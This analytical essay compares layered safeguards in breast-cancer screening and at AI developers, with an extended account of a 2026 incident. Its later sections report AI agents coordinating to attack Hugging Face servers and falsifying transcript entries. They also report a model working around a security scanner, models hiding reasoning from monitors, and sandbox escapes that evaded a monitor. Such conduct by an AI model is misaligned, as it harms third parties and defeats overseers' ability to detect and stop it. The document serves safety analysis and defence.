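Breast-cancer screening provides evidence from a working system on pairing readers that work differently. Normally, two radiologists with similar training examine each mammogram, forming two layers of checking. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared this with AI-supported reading in a randomised Swedish trial of 105,915 women. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% with two radiologists.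 Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer (their specificity).

The share of cancers missed therefore fell by about a quarter, but diversity was only one possible reason. The software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 9 or lower, and two read those that scored 10. The software also helped radiologists detect suspicious areas. Some of the gain may have come from directing attention to the riskiest cases, and the trial did not separate these effects.

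Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, tested the pairing more directly by replacing one of the two radiologists with AI. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with a 95% interval from no difference to 9% more. The first trial found a 29% increase in cancers detected at screening, but the trials differ in too many ways for the difference between their results to measure the effect of sorting.

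*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* gives some idea of how far the errors of radiologists and software overlap. The newer version of the software gave its highest score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, but to only 44.5% of those diagnosed between screenings. The cancers that radiologists missed were therefore harder for the software too, and some may not have been visible at the time. A radiologist might not have acted on a high score, but a second layer that flags almost half of the missed cancers is independent enough to be well worth having.

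### Measuring and buying diversity

Developers should test a checker, such as a filter, on errors that the main model has made. With a hundred such errors, they can estimate the share that the checker misses to within about ten percentage points. Importance sampling could help them collect that many dangerous failures. If there are three or more layers, developers should also count how often all of them fail together, since this can't be worked out from results for pairs.

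Some shared errors can be detected without knowing the correct answers. Gorbett and colleagues give two models a pair of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". One claim must be false, so if both models accept both claims, they share an error. With thresholds set to correct for the models' tendency to say yes, this method caught 30% to 78% of the false claims that both models had accepted in their answers. It cannot detect cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, so finding no shared errors does not show that the models are independent.

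*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) measures how much two models' ordinary text differs by compressing their answers to the same prompt, first separately and then together. If the combined file is much smaller than the total size of the separate files, the answers share many patterns. The paper compares 38 models this way, correcting for length and the mix of characters. Pairs whose answers shared fewer patterns also shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated sets of test questions, though the association was modest. Groups of five models chosen by this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable groups.

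New prompts are a cheap way to add diversity, but they made almost no difference in the programming tests. Using different models helped more. A checker that uses different information or a different method, such as a database that confirms a fact or a program that tests the code, shares fewer coupling factors with the model and may be a better use of money than a second language model.

A developer should also compare any combination with the best single model. Nogueira and colleagues' strongest pair of models reached 97% reliability by voting, but one of the two reached 98% on its own.

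## Layered safeguards at AI developers

A language model can cause harm because a user misuses it, or because the model does something nobody asked for. Large developers now use several layers of safeguards against both, and an incident at OpenAI in July 2026 showed how some of those layers perform. Developers publish much more about which safeguards they use than about how often those safeguards fail.

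### The layers in use

*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey by the research institute GovAI, covers developers' defences against people who might use AI for cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. These include data filtering, further training, monitoring, access control, and evaluations before release. Evaluations help a developer decide which layers a model needs, but do not stop an accident themselves. In November, OpenAI described its own layers in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which overlap with GovAI's list but also include sandboxes, isolated computers that restrict what a model can reach.

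| Layer | What it does | What outsiders can learn about it |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Keeps dangerous material out of the training text | Little, without two models that differ only in that text |
| Training | Makes the model refuse dangerous requests and stay within its task | Developers' own test results |
| Filters | Block dangerous queries and answers | How long experts need to get past them |
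| Access limits | Reserve some abilities for approved users | Which abilities need approval |
| Sandboxes | Restrict the files, tools and networks a model can use | Known escapes and simulated tests |
| Monitoring | Detects dangerous behaviour | Simulated tests and replays of past incidents |
| Incident response | Stops the model and limits the damage | Response times |

The best public evidence on training and filters comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AISI found that every system it tested was vulnerable to some form of bypass. But the time its experts needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. This is a real improvement,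 but it doesn't measure how often the safeguards fail, because once someone finds and shares a method, others can use it in seconds.

*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, describes how OpenAI relies on different safeguards at different stages. During research, OpenAI depends mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. It trains its most advanced models without internet access, inside a sandbox, a virtual machine and a network boundary, and has its strongest models attack this isolation to find weaknesses. Employees then try the model in their own work, where it can reach the internet and the company's messages and source code. At that stage, and after public release, OpenAI depends more on the model's training and on filters. After release, it also investigates suspicious users and reserves its strongest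 cybersecurity and biology tools for people it has vetted.

Stronger isolation makes a model less useful. An agent that books flights or repairs a company's software, for example, needs the connections that a research sandbox removes.

Monitoring can continue at every stage, but it costs money. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI describes a system in which small classifiers read the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to larger, more expensive automated investigators. These investigators examine the model's actions and any reasoning it has written. The system uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

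### Comparison with engineering practice

Bloomfield and Rushby examined company frameworks in 2024 and found no mention of diversity or defence in depth. They also criticised relying mainly on adjusting the model itself. Neither criticism still applies to OpenAI, which now organises its safeguards around defence in depth and no longer relies mainly on adjusting the model.

OpenAI says it designed its new network controls so that breaking into one program does not by itself give access to the internet or to other internal networks. This resembles civil aviation's ban on catastrophic single failures. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a fail-safe central switch that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it, and also halts output if the switch itself breaks down.

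AI developers still mostly lack the quantitative part of engineering practice. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the release of a highly capable model once its risks are "sufficiently minimized", but sets no numerical threshold for this. The figures that OpenAI has published for its layers are mainly times, costs and comparisons. None is a probability of failure on demand, which an engineer would need for a layers of protection analysis.

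There is also little evidence that the safeguards fail independently. Attacks by OpenAI's own models may reveal a weakness that several parts of the isolation share, but they do not show how often a model's training, filter and monitor all fail on the same occasion.

Several layers limit the severity of an accident. Cutting off a misbehaving model's internet access limits what it can damage, and stopping it quickly limits how long it can do damage. But OpenAI's classification of accidents gives little help with the most extreme ones. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the company counts a risk as systemic if a single incident could kill more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of property damage. Like aviation's catastrophic category, this category has no upper bound, so a $1 billion accident and a $1 trillion accident fall into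 the same class.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI acknowledges the gap. It calls a full safety case "an aspirational north star" and says it is hard to make one as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Its *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) describes these mitigations as being at an early stage and does not cover organisational security, risk governance or safety culture, where several of the failures in July 2026 occurred.

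### Attackers who choose and repeat

The layers in a chemical plant face demands that arrive more or less at random, whereas someone attacking an AI system chooses the demands and can learn from each failed attempt.

Consider three layers that each stop 99 of every 100 dangerous requests. If they fail independently and the requests are random, one request in a million gets past all three. An attacker working blindly would need about a million attempts. But if the attacker can tell which layer stopped an attempt, and can reuse whatever got past the earlier layers, the layers fall one at a time. Writing p_1, p_2 and p_3 for the chance that an attempt gets past each layer, the average number of attempts is

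- 1 / (p_1 × p_2 × p_3) = 1,000,000 for the blind attacker;
- 1/p_1 + 1/p_2 + 1/p_3 = 300 for the informed one.

A combination lock has the same weakness. Three dials with 100 positions each give a million combinations, but a thief who can feel each dial click into place needs at most 300 tries. A fourth dial would multiply the number of combinations by 100, but that thief would need at most 100 more tries.

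The developer can recover much of the lost protection by hiding which layer stopped a request and by acting on failed attempts. If each failure leads to the attacker's removal with probability d, the chance of getting past a layer before removal is

p / (p + (1 − p) × d).

With p = 0.01, this gives:

| Chance of removal after each failure | Attacker passes one layer | Attacker passes three layers |
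|---|---|---|
| 0 | Certain in the end | Certain in the end |
| 1% | 50% | 13% |
| 10% | 9% | 1 in 1,300 |
| 50% | 2% | 1 in 130,000 |

Monitoring and response are therefore more useful against an attacker than against random failures, because they prevent repeated attempts. The calculation assumes that removal is permanent. If an attacker can return under a new name, the developer also needs identity checks or a way to link accounts belonging to the same person, which is one reason OpenAI investigates users after release. The risk also grows with the number of attackers. If 1,000 people each have a 1 in 1,300 chance of succeeding, there is a 54% chance that at least one does.

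The model itself can also be the attacker. OpenAI reports that a model in internal use deliberately worked around a security scanner and told the user it was doing so. Each step looked acceptable by itself, but the sequence led to something the company would not have approved. OpenAI paused internal use of the model and added monitoring that examines the whole sequence of actions.

### The Hugging Face incident

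On 8 July 2026 OpenAI began a cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of AI agents. Each was supposed to work alone in a sandbox and break into a piece of test software. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to study the agents' behavior. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate on a shared message board. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the evaluation was scored.

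METR did not assess the safeguards, so the evidence about them comes from OpenAI's account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Layer | Condition in July | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The model's training | Present | Some agents refused, but most of those on the message board joined the attack |
| The instructions and software used in ChatGPT | Left out of the evaluation | Nothing |
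| Automatic review of actions | Left out | Nothing |
| Monitoring of written reasoning | Not running on this evaluation | Nothing |
| Sandbox | Present | Failed through a service that the sandboxes shared |
| Reporting by staff | Present | A team saw early signs in May, but the leaders who handled a related problem on 5 July did not know what they meant |
| OpenAI's security alerts | Present | Detected unusual activity on 19 July |
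| Hugging Face's own defences | Present but breached | Hugging Face cut off the agents on 13 July |

OpenAI had deliberately used fewer safeguards because the evaluation was meant to show what its models could do. That one decision left out several layers at once. The company had many other safeguards, but most of them protected customers and weren't connected to the system that failed. Uber had similarly switched off Volvo's automatic braking during its own tests in Tempe.

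The shared service was a coupling factor because it linked agents that should have been separate, so what one learned could help hundreds of others. After the service broke down on 4 July, OpenAI's security team fixed the immediate fault without investigating its cause. The team also deleted an earlier message board without realising its significance, and agents had set up another by 8 July.

Training was the weakest of the layers present. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board before the attack joined in. That is a very high probability of failure on demand, although these agents were a small and unusual part of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched. METR found that many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway.

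The attack ended partly through luck. METR found that a large share of the agents' runs stopped early on 12 July, for reasons it could not establish. Hugging Face cut off access the next day. OpenAI's own alert came six days after that, and its response stopped a separate intrusion into the company's research computers. The harm to Hugging Face was therefore limited in part by the victim's own safeguard and by an event that nobody had designed as one.

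### What the missing layers might have done

OpenAI later tested some of the layers it had left out. With the instructions and software used in ChatGPT, a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during the same evaluation fell by a factor of more than 100 in some tests. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

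These results are encouraging, but a hundredfold reduction can still leave a substantial risk when thousands of agents run together. If one agent in 100 starts to attack the infrastructure, a group of 10,000 will contain about 100 such agents. Reducing the rate to one in 10,000 still leaves a 63% chance that the group contains at least one, and one may be enough to start a message board that others find. The estimate for monitoring also comes from replaying an incident whose outcome OpenAI already knew. METR did not check either result.

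Monitors that read records of an agent's actions are also vulnerable to falsified records. METR found that agents had falsified entries in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it examined. The falsifications were small tests that agents had to take visible steps to set up, but they show that a failed sandbox can also damage the evidence a monitor depends on, giving the two layers a common-cause failure. The agents did not seem inclined to change the record of their reasoning, which made that record especially useful to the investigators.

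OpenAI could have removed some of the hazard without adding a layer. Its models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks (22%), and some of those 198 were impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A developer can remove impossible tasks from an evaluation or give agents an acceptable way to stop. OpenAI is now training its models to report a broken task instead of trying ever riskier ways to finish it.

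### Detection in 15 minutes, shutdown in 2.5 hours

OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning for all training and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. If the monitor reports that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alert is false. Otherwise they are expected to pause the activity.

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training sandbox reached the internet through a configuration error. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitor detected it within 15 minutes and that a person began to investigate three minutes later. But OpenAI did not stop the work for two and a half hours (Stan, 2026). The company then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and blocked the agent's route to the internet in two separate layers.

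The monitor worked, but the response took five times as long as the 30-minute rule allowed. A faster switch would solve only part of this problem, because nearly all of the permitted delay comes before anyone uses it. Control Room needs 35 seconds to halt a model, whereas OpenAI allows up to 30 minutes for an alert to go out and another 30 for staff to judge it. OpenAI has since arranged for research work to stop automatically if the monitor detects that a model has reached the internet. This removes the human delay for one clearly defined danger, but a false alarm will now also stop legitimate work.

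Outside scrutiny may reveal such weaknesses earlier. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will evaluate the company's safeguards, monitoring and model alignment. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks investigators need, including complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to run every model involved. In July, investigators could not run the main model behind the attack.

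### Reasoning that a monitor can read

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. It has become an important layer of defence because it may reveal a plan before the model carries it out, but a developer could weaken this layer by accident.

Suppose a developer penalises a model for taking shortcuts but accidentally applies the penalty to the model's written reasoning too. The model might then keep taking shortcuts but stop mentioning them. The monitor would detect fewer shortcuts, and the developer could mistake this for an improvement. According to METR, OpenAI tries to avoid training on its models' written reasoning.

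Visible reasoning may also become less informative without any such mistake, because a model that can do more without writing gives a monitor less to read. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI reports that several properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives the main figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems earlier models could solve this way would take the same student about six minutes.

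AISI also told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. Only nine months earlier, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* had reported a more reassuring result. AISI tested what models can do when instructed and did not measure how often they omit something important in ordinary use.

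A third experiment comes unusually close to measuring a probability of failure on demand. AISI had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model, succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. If those refusals count as successes for the model's training, all three layers (training, sandbox and monitor) failed together in 0.36 × 0.45, or about 16%, of runs. This calculation does not assume that the layers fail independently, because the 45% is already conditional on the model not refusing.

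These figures do not apply directly to a released product, because AISI tested an early version of the model with its safeguards switched off and used a deliberately weak sandbox. When an escape required the most complicated actions, the monitor caught nearly every attempt. A strong sandbox can thus make escape attempts easier to detect by forcing a model to take more actions that are visible to the monitor.

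In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable, although the measures are imperfect. They trace models' improved ability to reason without writing to better basic text prediction and some changes in architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can also make it easier for a model to control what it writes. Developers can also read a model's internal activity, as OpenAI's classifiers do. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring methods are still poorly understood.

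### Can outside layers make up for an unreliable model?

The Hugging Face incident intensified an old disagreement. Many security specialists thought OpenAI had simply neglected basic precautions, while many AI safety researchers thought the main problem was that the agents were willing to attack another company at all. Those researchers expect such incidents to become more damaging as agents learn to reason covertly.

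Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, take a middle position but put most of their confidence in outside layers, which researchers call AI control. They argue that known control methods would have prevented the attack, and that further spending on control is likely to achieve more than on alignment. They also say that developers will have to keep improving control as agents become more capable, and that companies should be legally liable for what their agents do.

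Kapoor and Narayanan's case is strong for the July attack. OpenAI's tests suggest that layers it already had but had not switched on would have made the attack much less likely or exposed it sooner. Kapoor and Narayanan also point out that the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still poor at hiding it and far from causing serious harm, which gave developers time to respond. But they admit they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

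One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, is more worried and calls the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". If later agents are better at concealing what they do, the next serious incident may not leave such a clear record. AISI's results give this concern some support, because the more capable models escaped the weak sandbox unnoticed more often.

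Outside layers differ in whether they have to be as capable as the model they restrain. A computer with no internet connection does not become easier to leave because the model on it can write a better argument. Monitors, however, have to understand what the model is doing. OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models, so that the safeguards improve along with the models. This may be the only way to keep up, but it also makes the outer layers learned components, with many of the weaknesses that researchers have found language models share.

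Outside layers can therefore make up for a good deal of unreliability in a model when the developer can isolate the work and stop it without much harm. Training runs and internal evaluations usually meet both conditions. An agent that manages someone's email and bank account can't be isolated, because it needs those connections to be useful. The developer can limit the size of a payment or require approval before the agent sends a message, but each permission the developer grants makes safety depend more on the model's behaviour.
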